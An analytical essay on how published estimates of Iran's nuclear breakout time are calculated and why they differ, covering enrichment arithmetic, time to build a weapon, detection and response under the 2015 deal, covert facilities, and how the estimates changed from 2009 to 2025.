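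In early 2020 the gap was smaller and had more than one cause. Lincy and Milhollin calculated a breakout time of at least 2.3 months with 6,104 IR-1s and enough reactor-grade uranium, compared with the Institute's 3.8. Their organisation usually assumes 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium per weapon, and using the Institute's 25 kg would raise their figure to about 2.9 months. The remaining difference of about a month must come from the Institute's allowances for inefficiency, set-up and the quality of the stock, partly offset by any time the extra IR-2ms save. The Arms Control Association used the IAEA's June 2020 report to estimate a range of three to six months, and a leaked Israeli assessment from the same month gave six.

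Different definitions of breakout can also look like a technical disagreement about centrifuges. In 2022 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* put the time at zero because it counted Iran's 43.1 kg of 60 percent enriched uranium as enough for an explosive without further enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *The Last Chance to Restore Compliance with the 2015 Iran Nuclear Deal* gave less than ten days as of early June because it counted the time needed to enrich uranium to weapon-grade.

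Matching estimates can be just as misleading. For 9,000 IR-1s starting from natural uranium, the Wisconsin Project estimated 6.8 months and Heinonen six to seven. But Heinonen assumed 5,000 SWU of work and 1 SWU per machine a year, while the Wisconsin Project assumed 4,000 and 0.79, and these differences nearly cancel out. Their estimates differed more for low-enriched uranium, at 1.6 months for the Wisconsin Project and three for Heinonen.

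### The worst-case convention

Most of these figures are meant as minimums. In *New Uranium Enrichment Calculator*, FAS described the result of its early calculator for Iran as a "not before" date, because the program did not account for management errors, supply problems or misallocated resources.

The Institute aims for a less extreme "credible worst-case", or realistic minimum, which allows for breakage and inefficient cascades but not for every delay that Iran's programme has suffered. Albright and Burkhard reject ideal-cascade calculations because these give implausibly short breakout times. Two estimates described as worst cases may therefore differ by a factor of two, as do the estimates of 1.4 and 3.1 months for the secret plant.

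The Arms Control Association objects that such estimates mislead when people treat them as a measure of danger, partly because they give the minimum time for a single weapon, and a government is unlikely to want only one. An untested bomb has little value as a deterrent, and a state that planned for several would need more material and give others more time to notice. Lincy and Milhollin's 2020 estimates were 2.3 months for one bomb, starting with enough low-enriched uranium, and at least a year for five. The Association also fears that a short deadline encourages the belief that a state must be stopped before it has enough material for one weapon, which can then be used to argue for a military strike.

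Albright and Burkhard reply that nobody can assign probabilities to all the ways a dash might go, so a realistic worst case is the most defensible way to describe the risk. An analyst who built in delays would be guessing, and Iran might move faster than the guess. They add that the worst case must fit what is known about the programme. Albright and Stricker also defend breakout time as a practical tool for negotiators, who can calculate it from a few published inputs and use it to compare proposed limits on centrifuges.

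That reply is sound for someone designing limits or inspections, who needs to know how little time there might be. It doesn't help anyone who wants to know how long Iran would actually take, and the Association's complaint is strongest where officials quote a minimum as if it were an estimate of that time. The Institute's figures are also not strict minimums. By its own account in 2021, its calculations ignored two things that would shorten the time: Iran's ability to build and install advanced centrifuges quickly, and its practice of skipping enrichment steps.

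### How experience changed the American estimate

Iran's breakout time under the 2015 limits was supposed to be a year. By early 2022, American officials expected it to be significantly less than a year under a revived agreement with the same limits, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*. The Congressional Research Service attributes the change to the knowledge Iran had gained by operating more sophisticated centrifuges.

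The reasoning depends on which centrifuges Iran would trust. Brewer, in *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, explains that before the agreement Iran had so little experience with advanced centrifuges that it would probably have relied on IR-1s in a dash. Brewer is a former official of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares assessments for the US government. By October 2021 Iran had been running cascades of IR-2ms and IR-4s, and analysts had reportedly concluded that it was, or soon would be, confident enough to use them in a dash. Iran would keep that confidence even if the centrifuges were removed. The analysts' conclusion brought the official view closer to the assumption the Institute had favoured for 2016.

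Outside estimates of breakout time under a revived 2015 agreement (the JCPOA) were similar. The Institute expected five to six months if Iran put its advanced centrifuges into storage. JINSA, an American advocacy group, estimated 4.8 to 6.5 months in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (2022).

*Coming Up Short*, a 2026 newsletter post, uses a deliberately crude model to show why the same limits now give a shorter breakout time. The model starts with 5,000 SWU a year of capacity and 300 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent, roughly what the agreement allowed. If Iran adds two cascades of IR-1s a month, after seven months it has the 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium it needs. Enriching that to 90 percent takes almost two more months, and reconfiguring the plant brings the total closer to a year. If Iran instead adds six cascades a month, a rate it reached in 2025, of machines that each do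 6 SWU a year, the total falls to four or five months. At that rate, Iran would need only six or seven months even if it began with no centrifuges installed and no enriched uranium.

The faster cases assume that Iran has the centrifuges ready to install. This is uncertain because its centrifuge factories were damaged and had gone several years without full monitoring. Iran Watch, the Wisconsin Project's website, calculates that if Iran had made 10 percent more centrifuges between February 2021 and May 2025 than it installed at declared sites, it would have more than 1,300 unused advanced machines. At 4 SWU a year each, they could do about 5,200 SWU a year, nearly enough to make a significant quantity from natural uranium.

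## From weapon-grade material to a working weapon

Breakout time ends when a state has produced a quantity of weapon-grade uranium, which leaves the centrifuges as a gas. The state still has to convert the gas to metal, shape the metal into components, make the device's other parts and assemble it. It may then test the device. To put the weapon on a missile, the state also has to make it small enough to fit and sturdy enough to work after the flight. Published estimates of how long this would take Iran range from a few months to two years.

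### Why weaponization is hard to see and to time

Inspectors can count the centrifuges at a declared enrichment plant, but most weaponization work needs much less space and no nuclear material. Iran Watch notes that a state could make the other components in laboratories, where the work would be hard to detect. Converting uranium to metal is a partial exception, because the state must account for the uranium to the IAEA. In August 2021 Iran told the agency that it had made 200 grams of uranium metal enriched to 20 percent at its Esfahan site.

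Weaponization also has no equivalent of the SWU formula. The time it takes depends on how skilled the engineers are, what they have already done, and how sure the leaders want to be that the device will work. According to FDD (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, Iran probably knew how to make nuclear weapons but lacked confidence in certain components, and so in the device as a whole. One way to gain confidence is a "cold test" of a complete device with a substitute for the weapon-grade uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security thought Iran might still need to do this before it had a crude weapon. A cold test produces no nuclear explosion, so it is much harder for outsiders to detect than a nuclear test.

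Levite and Dalton doubt that either a programme's own scientists or foreign experts can estimate well how long this work will take. The scientists know the state of each part but have never assembled a weapon, and they may overpromise to their superiors, as Iraq's apparently did to Saddam Hussein. Foreign experts mostly come from established nuclear powers. Their experience may be decades old, and it reflects their own governments' standards of caution and reliability, which a state in a hurry may not share.

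### Whether a test marks the line

If outsiders can't follow weaponization, they have to judge a state by something they can observe. In 2012 President Obama's red line for Iran, the point at which he might use force, was a nuclear weapon. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and many American politicians wanted it at a "nuclear weapons capability", which many people took to mean one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Israeli officials put their own line even earlier, at 240 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Iran would have needed another month or two to make a significant quantity from that.

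Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, trace this disagreement to different assumptions about testing. Netanyahu's position assumes that a state can rely on an untested bomb, so having the material is nearly equivalent to having the weapon, and that outsiders would lose track of the programme once the material existed. Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary, said he did not know how anyone could verify that Iran had stopped short of assembling a weapon. Obama's position assumes that a state ready to build an arsenal will test first and that others will notice. American intelligence would probably see the preparations, and an international network of sensors makes it nearly impossible to hide the explosion.

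Hymans and Gratias agree with Obama. They argue that a weapon deters only if adversaries believe in it, and that a test gives them reason to. A test also provides hard data, whereas intelligence agencies have often been wrong about how much material a secretive state holds.

Two of their cases show that a country's stock of fissile material can be a poor guide to whether it has working weapons. Japan has separated enough plutonium for thousands of weapons but has built none, which they attribute partly to domestic institutions that could block a quick decision to do so. American officials inferred from North Korea's plutonium that it had one or two weapons in the early 1990s, but its first test, in 2006, largely failed.

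Israel is the clearest case of a country arming without testing first, as it almost certainly did. Many scholars add South Africa and Pakistan, but Hymans and Gratias question both. They cite circumstantial evidence that South Africa carried out a secret test in 1979, before it built its weapons. They also reject the usual date of 1990 for Pakistan, relying on former president Pervez Musharraf's statement that the country had no operational weapons until about a year after its 1998 tests. Levite and Dalton, however, write that Pakistan reportedly began making weapons in the early 1990s and stored the parts separately. Even in hindsight, experts can differ by most of a decade on when a country acquired the bomb.

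Nuclear tests can also be misleading indicators. India exploded a device in 1974 but, according to Levite and Dalton, probably did not start producing a stockpile of weapon components until the 1980s or early 1990s. In 1977, American and Soviet intelligence found that South Africa was preparing a test site, though it had not yet made any highly enriched uranium. The two governments pressed South Africa not to test, but it later acquired a handful of weapons anyway.

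Hymans and Gratias then ask whether Iran would follow Israel's example and do without a test. Israel could do so because of an unusual set of conditions. Its politicians were uneasy about the bomb and preferred not to discuss it, and the state was strong enough to keep the secret. The United States went along with the silence, no neighbour had nuclear weapons, and Israeli scientists had reportedly seen data from French tests. Iran, by contrast, had quarrelling factions, a hostile United States, nuclear-armed rivals and a poor technical record.

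They also counted Iran's tests of medium-range missiles and space rockets, on the theory that a government treats its most important weapons alike. They found 35 between 1998 and 2012, and classified 16 as mainly technical, 12 as signals to foreign governments and seven as meant for a domestic audience. Three of the first four failed, which gave Iran good reason to keep testing. Israel, by contrast, first deployed ballistic missiles almost twenty years before its first known launch from its own territory.

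This is weaker evidence than the nuclear cases because a missile launch has far milder consequences for a government than a nuclear explosion, which would end any claim to be keeping to the NPT. The need for a test also depends on the design. Hymans and Gratias acknowledge that experts consider the simplest kind of uranium weapon reliable without a full test. They expected Iran to test partly because the IAEA had found signs of interest in a more demanding design that uses less uranium. A state could choose the simpler design to avoid testing, and outsiders might not know which it had chosen.

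Their argument about when a state has an arsenal it would trust is persuasive. But a test comes too late to serve as a warning, because the device already exists by then. A government that wants to prevent the weapon needs some estimate of the work that comes before the test.

### The weapon as a project

One way to make such an estimate is to plan the whole project as an engineering company would. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown et al., 2006) divides the work into about 200 tasks, from processing uranium ore to final assembly, with about 600 rules on how the timing of one task constrains another. Each task has a normal duration, which more money, labour or materials can shorten, but only to a fixed minimum. The project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent tasks, which planners call the critical path. Other tasks have slack, meaning they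 can run somewhat late without delaying the finish.

The hypothetical state in the model works in secret to build a first batch of six simple weapons. The model gives the earliest date the state could finish them.

| Starting point | Weeks to completion |
|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate | 338 |
| The same, with all resources doubled | 260 |
| Uranium hexafluoride and a prototype centrifuge process | 216 |
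| Weapon-grade uranium metal for all six weapons | 208 |

A state that already has all the weapon-grade uranium it needs has a breakout time of zero, but in this model it takes another four years to finish a weapon. Having the material saves only 130 of the 338 weeks the project would otherwise take, because much of the other work can be done during enrichment. A state that has the gas and a prototype centrifuge process, but still has to enrich its uranium, finishes only eight weeks later than the state that already has the material.

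The four-year figure does not transfer easily to a country like Iran. The task durations are the modellers' own estimates, and the state in the model has no earlier weapons work to draw on. It also wants six weapons rather than one. But the structure of the model applies more widely, and it makes clear when a delay matters:

delay to the project = delay to the task − slack in that task

If the slack is larger than the delay, the project finishes on time. In an example from Harney and colleagues, the purchase of a piece of equipment has 24 weeks of slack. An embargo that held up the purchase for 20 weeks would not delay the weapon, but one that held it up for 30 weeks would delay the weapon by six.

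In *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009) use the same model to find the most damaging delays. They report that military planners usually want to target the critical path, and show with a small example why this can be a mistake. In the example, each task on the critical path takes four weeks and outside action can add two, so targeting one delays the project by two weeks. A task off the path takes twelve weeks and has two weeks of slack, but outside action can add six, so targeting it delays the project by four weeks.

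In the full model, an outside government chooses which of the state's tasks to delay, within a budget. The state sees the delays and replans, either by changing its enrichment method or by spending more to speed up other tasks. Brown and colleagues look for the set of delays that makes the state finish as late as possible, even after its best response. Loading the enrichment cascade was a weak point however much effort the outside government made, because all three enrichment methods in the model require it. Delaying that step would not slow a state that already had its weapon-grade uranium.

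### Crude devices and missile warheads

Estimates for Iran are much shorter than four years, partly because it had a coordinated weapons programme, the Amad Plan, until 2003. Before the strikes of June 2025, they ranged from a few months to two years, according to Iran Watch. David Albright's figures for the two ends of that range are for different weapons. In *Going for the Bomb*, he writes that a crash programme could produce a crude device in six months or less. Iran could explode it underground or deliver it by truck or ship, and perhaps by a large aircraft, but probably not by missile. Reviving the Amad Plan, by his estimate, would take about two years and yield a missile warhead, along with the facilities to make several more each year.

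The Jerusalem Post's *Iran could have 4 ‘crude’ nukes in 3 months* reports that Israeli intelligence and nuclear experts estimated Iran would need six months to two years to build a deliverable weapon. That range starts at 90 percent enrichment, so it excludes any time needed to reach that level.

| Estimate | Device | Time | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright, crash programme | One crude device | Six months or less | Start of the programme |
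| Albright, Amad Plan revived | Missile warhead and means to make more | Two years | Start of the programme |
| Israeli experts, in The Jerusalem Post | Missile warhead | Six months to two years | Reaching 90 percent |
| Harney and colleagues | Six simple weapons, no earlier weapons work | Four years | Having the uranium metal |

Press reports often leave out what kind of device an estimate refers to. The headline of *Iran could build a nuclear missile within six months, experts warn* (2025), from the British defence institute RUSI, gives six months for a missile, but Albright's six-month estimate is for a crude device. The summary beneath the headline covers only how quickly Iran could enrich the uranium.

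The six-month figure also has fewer independent sources than its frequent use suggests. It appears in Albright's December 2022 report for the Institute for Science and International Security, *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons*. The Jerusalem Post took it from that report, and FDD credited Albright for it in February 2025. The American estimate of three to six months, made before the 2025 strikes, offers some separate support.

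The estimate a government should use depends on what it fears. A single crude device might be enough for a state that wants to show it has joined the nuclear powers, and the Institute expected that Iran could reveal such a device through a test or a leak. A state that wants to threaten a distant enemy with prompt retaliation needs a missile warhead. Governments worried mainly about a missile warhead have longer to act, but they would have to tolerate a crude bomb in the meantime.

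### When enrichment is no longer the slow step

Since enrichment and the making of other components can overlap, a simplified version of the critical path gives the time to a weapon, T, as

T = max(b, w) + a

where b is breakout time, w is the time needed for the parts that don't require the enriched uranium, and a is the work that has to wait for it, such as making the core and final assembly. Suppose that w is five months and a is one month. With a breakout time of twelve months, the weapon takes thirteen. Cutting breakout time to five months brings the total down to six, but cutting it further, to a week, changes nothing. The total is still six months because w has become the longest step.

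Breakout time was therefore a fairly good measure of Iran's distance from a weapon when it was about a year, but a poor one once it had fallen to days. Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium grew more than ninefold between 2022 and May 2025, but Albright's estimate of the time needed for a crude device was six months both near the start of that period and in early 2025. The extra uranium increased the number of weapons Iran could potentially build but had little effect on how soon it could build the first. By then, that depended on progress on the components, which enrichment figures don't measure.

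A short breakout time still reduces the warning, because it lets a state leave the most visible step until last. If the state makes the other components undetected, outsiders get only b + a of warning. In the example, that is thirteen months with a one-year breakout time and about five weeks with a one-week breakout time. Albright describes a similar plan, in which Iran diverts its safeguarded uranium only two months before the weapon is due. Western governments might then have less than two months to respond.

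Analysts disagree about how long weaponization would take. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Response to Bulletin Iran article* disputes a short estimate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Institute argues that turning weapon-grade uranium into a device would take Iran at least twice as long as the *Bulletin* article claimed, even after four months of secret preparation, and that the device would still not fit a missile.

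In June 2025, strikes damaged the Esfahan facilities that Iran had used or planned to use for making uranium metal, which probably lengthened a, and Israel killed several senior scientists with experience of weapons research, which may have lengthened w. Neither loss affects breakout time. Iran Watch calculates that a secret plant with about 3,100 centrifuges, once built and running, could enrich enough of the 60 percent stock for five weapons in about two weeks. If Iran recovered that stock and built such a plant, its breakout time could return to days, even though building a working weapon would take longer than before the strikes.

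## Detection, response and the one-year target of the 2015 Iran deal

Governments estimate breakout time to judge whether they could stop a dash. They can't respond until they know about it, so the period that matters to them is the warning time:

warning time = breakout time − delay before detection

Other governments can stop a dash for a bomb only if the warning time is longer than their response time. Heinonen's March 2015 fact sheet for the Washington Institute similarly divides breakout time into detection time and "action time", the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance. He warned that both are hard to estimate, because administrative delays and disagreements could easily take several months.

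### One year compared with two weeks

Heinonen estimated that if Iran did nothing to hide a dash, the IAEA would notice within about two weeks at worst. The agency's Board of Governors would then need another week or two to act, for example by referring the matter to the UN Security Council. If Iran concealed the work, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which pick up traces of enriched uranium. The results would take at least two months, and a second set to confirm them would add about another month.

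One response to a violation is the return of UN sanctions under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA, the formal name of the Iran deal. A commission of the parties has 15 days to settle a complaint. Foreign ministers and an advisory board can then review it in parallel for another 15 days, and the commission has five more to consider the board's opinion. If the complaint reaches the Security Council, the old sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council votes otherwise. The procedure takes 65 days if nobody extends it.

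The table puts these delays one after another, in days. In the two-week case it assumes that inspectors notice the dash within a day.

| | One year, open dash | One year, concealed | Two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 365 | 365 | 14 |
| Delay before detection | 14 | 90 | 1 |
| Warning time | 351 | 275 | 13 |
| Board of Governors | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Return of UN sanctions | 65 | 65 | 65 |
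| Time left | 272 | 196 | −66 |

With a breakout time of one year, governments would have between six and nine months left for the sanctions to take effect or for another response. If it were two weeks, Iran would have the material before the Board's two weeks were up, and more than two months before the sanctions returned. Faster detection could not bring the sanctions back in time, so governments would need a response they had already prepared, most obviously a military strike.

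Fast detection matters more when breakout time is short. Detecting a dash after one day instead of two weeks adds 13 days of warning. That is a minor improvement if breakout takes a year, since late detection would still leave 351 days, but if breakout takes two weeks, late detection would leave no warning at all. The Institute for Science and International Security raised this problem in September 2023, when it put Iran's breakout time at 12 days. It warned that the IAEA might not detect a dash promptly if Iran delayed inspectors' access, as Bernard reports in *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*.

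A year may leave less time to respond than the table suggests. Heinonen and Simon Henderson argued in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (Washington Institute, June 2015) that establishing almost any violation would probably take several months. The IAEA and the American agencies would have to agree on the technical finding, and political leaders would have to accept it and then persuade other governments. If this took six months, it would use up nearly all of the 196 days left in the concealed case.

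### How inspections determine the detection delay

In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA set target times for detecting an abrupt diversion, the removal of a significant quantity of nuclear material within a short time. It based these targets on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components.

| Material | Conversion time | Target detection time |
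|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals assume that the state has already built its conversion plants, tested the process and made the other parts of the weapon. Even so, the one-month goal for the most dangerous materials is longer than their conversion time, so inspectors could meet it and still discover a diversion after the state had finished the metal components.

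The IAEA allowed longer targets for states where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. In the 2022 edition, the agency describes detection time as the time available to detect a step towards a weapon, and says it sets performance targets for each state individually.

The goals determine how often inspectors visit. If a state removes material just after a visit, no one can notice until the next one. Inspectors may miss the removal even then, because they check only a sample of the material. According to the 2001 glossary, the agency planned its samples for either a 90 percent or a 20 percent chance of detection. If inspectors came monthly and each visit had the same independent chance of detection, the average delay would be slightly more than a month at 90 percent and five months at 20 percent.

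Annual inspections would be far too infrequent for a large enrichment plant. The Wisconsin Project estimated Iran's breakout time in 2015 at 1.6 months, so a breakout could begin and end between two annual visits.

Cameras and seals cover the time between visits, but if inspectors have to collect the recordings or examine the seals in person, how soon they detect a violation still depends on when they visit. The JCPOA therefore provided for instruments that measure enrichment continuously and electronic seals that transmit their status to inspectors. Iran also agreed to let the measurements be collected automatically and sent to an IAEA office at each site, to accept a long-term IAEA presence, and to raise the number of inspectors cleared to work in the country to between 130 and 150.

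With these arrangements, inspectors might notice an open attempt to produce weapons-grade uranium at Natanz within days. They would still have to rule out a faulty instrument or an innocent explanation before governments acted. Iran could also refuse them entry. The IAEA's 2001 glossary treats a refusal, or a broken seal, as a possible sign of diversion, so a refusal would give some warning even though inspectors couldn't tell what was happening inside.

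### The limits in the 2015 deal

The American negotiators set out to raise Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Obama, later wrote that the goal was to leave enough time for an international response. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time also let the negotiators express their aims in numbers and compare technical limits, and helped in "selling it politically".

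Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Iran agreed to operate no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, all at Natanz, for ten years. For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, measured as uranium hexafluoride. Another 1,044 IR-1s could stay at Fordow, but without uranium. Iran would store its surplus centrifuges, including its IR-2ms, under IAEA monitoring.

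These limits are enough to rebuild the one-year figure. Three hundred kilograms of hexafluoride contains about 203 kg of uranium. Making that much 3.67 percent uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3 percent tails, takes about 940 SWU, which Iran would already have done before a dash began. A significant quantity at 90 percent takes about 5,360 SWU from natural uranium, so about 4,420 would remain. If each IR-1 does 0.9 SWU a year, then

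5,060 × 0.9 ≈ 4,550 SWU a year

4,420 / 4,550 ≈ 0.97 years, or 11.6 months

The number of machines and the size of the stock come from the agreement, but the output of an IR-1 does not. Heinonen and Henderson, citing the Institute for Science and International Security, report that the American government assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, while Iran used 0.66. They doubted both figures. In 2014 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had said that IR-1s yielded "less than 2 SWUs" in practice. They presumed that he was counting kilograms of hexafluoride and converted his figure to 1.3 SWU for uranium. Here is the same calculation with each value:

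| Annual output of one IR-1 (SWU) | Source of the figure | Breakout time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | Iran | 15.9 |
| 0.79 | Wisconsin Project, from production at Natanz | 13.3 |
| 0.9 | American government, low end | 11.6 |
| 1.0 | American government, high end | 10.5 |
| 1.3 | Heinonen and Henderson's reading of the Iranian statement | 8.1 |

The last line matches Heinonen and Henderson's own estimate of seven or eight months. It relies on an official's remark and a guess about which units he meant, whereas the Wisconsin Project's figure comes from years of recorded production. A year is a reasonable estimate of breakout time with the centrifuges Iran was allowed to run, but it could easily be a month or two shorter or longer, depending on the output per centrifuge.

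The estimate could also change with the tails assay, which is the share of uranium-235 left in the depleted uranium. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives 0.3 to 0.4 percent as typical. At 0.4 percent, the breakout time falls from 11.6 months to 10.4, provided that Iran has enough natural uranium, because enriching this way uses more of it.

The calculation omits the time needed to rearrange the cascades, and it assumes that Iran adds no centrifuges during the breakout. Heinonen and Henderson proposed limiting total capacity to 5,000 SWU a year, since a limit on the number of centrifuges does not restrict how productive each one is. The negotiators kept a limit on the number but restricted Iran to its least productive model.

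The final text also addressed Heinonen and Henderson's objection about the research cascades at Natanz. These could do 1,300 to 1,700 SWU a year, enough to cut breakout time to about eight months if Iran kept them. The text required Iran to dismantle or disable the cascades and keep only small numbers of centrifuges for testing.

The centrifuges in storage were a harder problem, because Iran could reinstall them. The American estimate of one year left out the stored IR-2ms, and counting them shortens the breakout time to about eight months. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* notes that Iran reinstalled them relatively quickly after 2018.

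The one-year target depended on limiting both Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium and its centrifuges, but the stock limit contributed more. By the Wisconsin Project's figures, cutting the number of operating centrifuges from 9,000 to 5,060 would have raised breakout time only from 1.6 to 2.9 months if Iran had kept enough low-enriched uranium for a weapon. Removing that uranium but leaving 9,000 centrifuges in operation would have raised it to 6.8 months. With both limits, 5,060 centrifuges starting from natural uranium would need twelve months.

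A state can also exceed a limit on its uranium stock gradually. Heinonen called this "creep-out" and thought Iran was already doing it under the interim agreement of November 2013, because its stock of 3.5 percent uranium hexafluoride had stayed above the expected 7.5 tonnes. A small excess shortens the breakout time only slightly and gives other governments little reason to act, but repeated excesses would add up.

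### Was a year the right target?

Supporters of the deal presented the one-year breakout time as proof that it had rolled back Iran's programme. Before the text was final, the non-proliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis wrote in *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under the Iran Deal* that most experts considered an agreement worthwhile if it lengthened Iran's path to a weapon to at least a year. According to the Arms Control Association, critics complained that the deal achieved "only" twelve months, and only for its first decade.

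Good evidence supports the complaint about duration. The limit on centrifuges was due to end after ten years, five years before the limit on the stock. The Associated Press obtained Iran's unpublished plan for the later years, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) calculated from it that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13. If the stock was still 300 kg, a four-month breakout would require a capacity of about 13,000 SWU a year, nearly three times that of the 5,060 IR-1s.

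How serious that would be depends on how much warning a government thinks it needs. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* counts Iran as having acquired a nuclear weapons capability once its breakout time is roughly four weeks or less. By that standard, four months would still leave a margin. Under the sanctions procedure, four months would leave about four weeks after an open dash and no time after a concealed one.

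American estimates of weaponization complicate the case for a one-year breakout time. When the negotiations ended, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran would need about a year to do the work of building a weapon apart from producing the nuclear material, and that it could do both at once. If so, Iran was already about a year from a weapon when its breakout time was two or three months, and the deal did little to lengthen that total. The deal did lengthen the warning, because Iran would have to start enriching at the beginning of that year instead of in its last two or three months.

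The most basic objection is that the negotiators' main number covered the less likely route to a bomb. Breakout time measures how long a dash for a bomb would take at declared plants, but the American government had long thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. Lewis adds that many experts considered it unlikely that Tehran would start a crisis by racing to a single weapon under inspection.

This is a fair criticism of treating the year as a measure of the whole danger, but it doesn't show that the limits on declared plants were a mistake. A dash at those plants may have been unlikely partly because the breakout time was long enough for inspectors to detect it and governments to respond. The limit on the declared stock also increases the time a secret plant would need to produce enough material for a bomb.

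### Production in secret facilities

In a sneak-out, a state makes the weapon material where inspectors don't go. Heinonen describes two versions. The state could build a separate chain, from the uranium mine to the enrichment plant, or it could produce low-enriched uranium at a declared plant and finish the enrichment at a small secret one.

The published estimate doesn't cover either version, because its inputs come from declarations and inspections. Nobody outside the state knows how many centrifuges a secret plant has or when they started. An analyst can calculate a breakout time for an assumed plant, but can't check the assumption. Detection could also take longer than breakout, in which case other governments would learn of the material only after the state had it.

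States have hidden nuclear work before. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it near research sites under IAEA safeguards, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). Heinonen also counts Libya's programme and North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant as surprises. Iran built its Fordow plant secretly inside a mountain, but American and other intelligence services found it.

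After Iraq, the IAEA began to search harder for activities and material that states had not declared. In 1997 its members approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Under the JCPOA, Iran agreed to apply the protocol provisionally. It also accepted monitoring of its uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and of its centrifuge rotors and bellows, two of the machine's main components, for 20 years. To supply a secret enrichment plant, Iran would then need a secret source of uranium and a secret centrifuge factory, or would have to divert material and parts that inspectors were monitoring.

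The cap on declared uranium would also slow a breakout that used that uranium in a secret plant. Suppose the plant has 1,000 IR-2ms and each does 4 SWU a year. With all the 3.67 percent enriched uranium it needed, about 1,100 kg of hexafluoride, it could make a significant quantity in a little under six months. With only the permitted 300 kg and natural uranium for the rest, it would take about 13 months. Inspectors and intelligence services would have more time to find the plant, though they would still have to work out where to look.

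American and IAEA officials said before and after the deal took effect in 2016 that they were confident they could detect a dash or a secret effort. Neither the United States nor the IAEA has publicly described any evidence that Iran was covertly producing weapon material. How reassuring that is depends on how thorough the search was, because an undetected programme would leave the same public record as no programme.

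### When inspectors lose access

If inspections stop, breakout time can still be calculated, but the inputs become out of date. For example, if Iran had the plant and stock that the JCPOA allowed at the last inspection, its breakout time would be 11.6 months. By then enriching at full capacity, it could add about 120 kg of 3.67 percent uranium hexafluoride a month. After six months, the stock could be a little over 1,000 kg and the breakout time 5.6 months.

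Each month of unobserved enrichment at full capacity shortens the breakout time by a month, because Iran has already done that much of the work. If the plant stood idle, the breakout time is still 11.6 months. After six months without observation, an analyst with no other information can therefore say only that the breakout time is between 5.6 and 11.6 months, and the lower figure falls if Iran may also have installed more machines. After a year without observation, Iran could already have the material.

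The detection delay becomes unknown at the same time. When inspectors are present, analysts can at least estimate it from factors such as how often the inspectors visit and how long laboratory analysis takes. Without inspectors, governments must rely on satellites, informants and intercepted messages, which may reveal a dash within days or miss it entirely. Subtracting an unknown delay from an uncertain breakout time gives no usable warning time, even if analysts can still calculate how quickly a given set of centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

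The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025. Returning inspectors can weigh the uranium they are shown and count the installed centrifuges, but they can't observe what the state produced or moved while they were away. Heinonen argued in 2015 that inspectors needed a baseline for the total number and location of Iran's centrifuges. After a long gap, they have to establish that baseline again, partly from the state's own records, before they can rule out a missing stock or a secret plant.

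## Breakout estimates for Iran and what followed

Between 2009 and 2025, published estimates of Iran's breakout time fell from months or years to less than a week, though they rose for a while after the agreements of 2013 and 2015, which reduced Iran's uranium stock and the number of centrifuges it ran. Iran is not known to have rushed to build a weapon during those years. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since.

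### Early estimates and the red line of 2012

In March 2009 two Princeton researchers, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp, estimated that Iran would need roughly one to three years to break out. Albright, Brannan and Shire (2009), writing for the Institute for Science and International Security, called this estimate flawed in *Nuclear Weapon Breakout Scenarios*. The Institute's own estimates were soon criticized as too long. In 2011 Greg Jones put the time at two months. The Institute replied that this was far too short and kept its estimate of six months for the main plant at Natanz. In *Greg Jones Response to ISIS Critique of NPEC Calculations*, Jones objected that the Institute's critique was entirely qualitative.

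A year later the Institute's own estimate for Natanz was two to four months, according to the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Iran's Enrichment Pace*. This doesn't prove that Jones had been right in 2011, because Iran's stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent had grown in the meantime. That stock also made the result sensitive to how much uranium a weapon was assumed to need. In *The Iranian Nuclear Program*, Zarif (2012) calculated that the Fordow plant would need 4.3 months to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium but only 1.9 months to make 15 kg. The time falls by more than half although the quantity falls by only two-fifths, probably because the 20 percent stock would have supplied most of the smaller amount.

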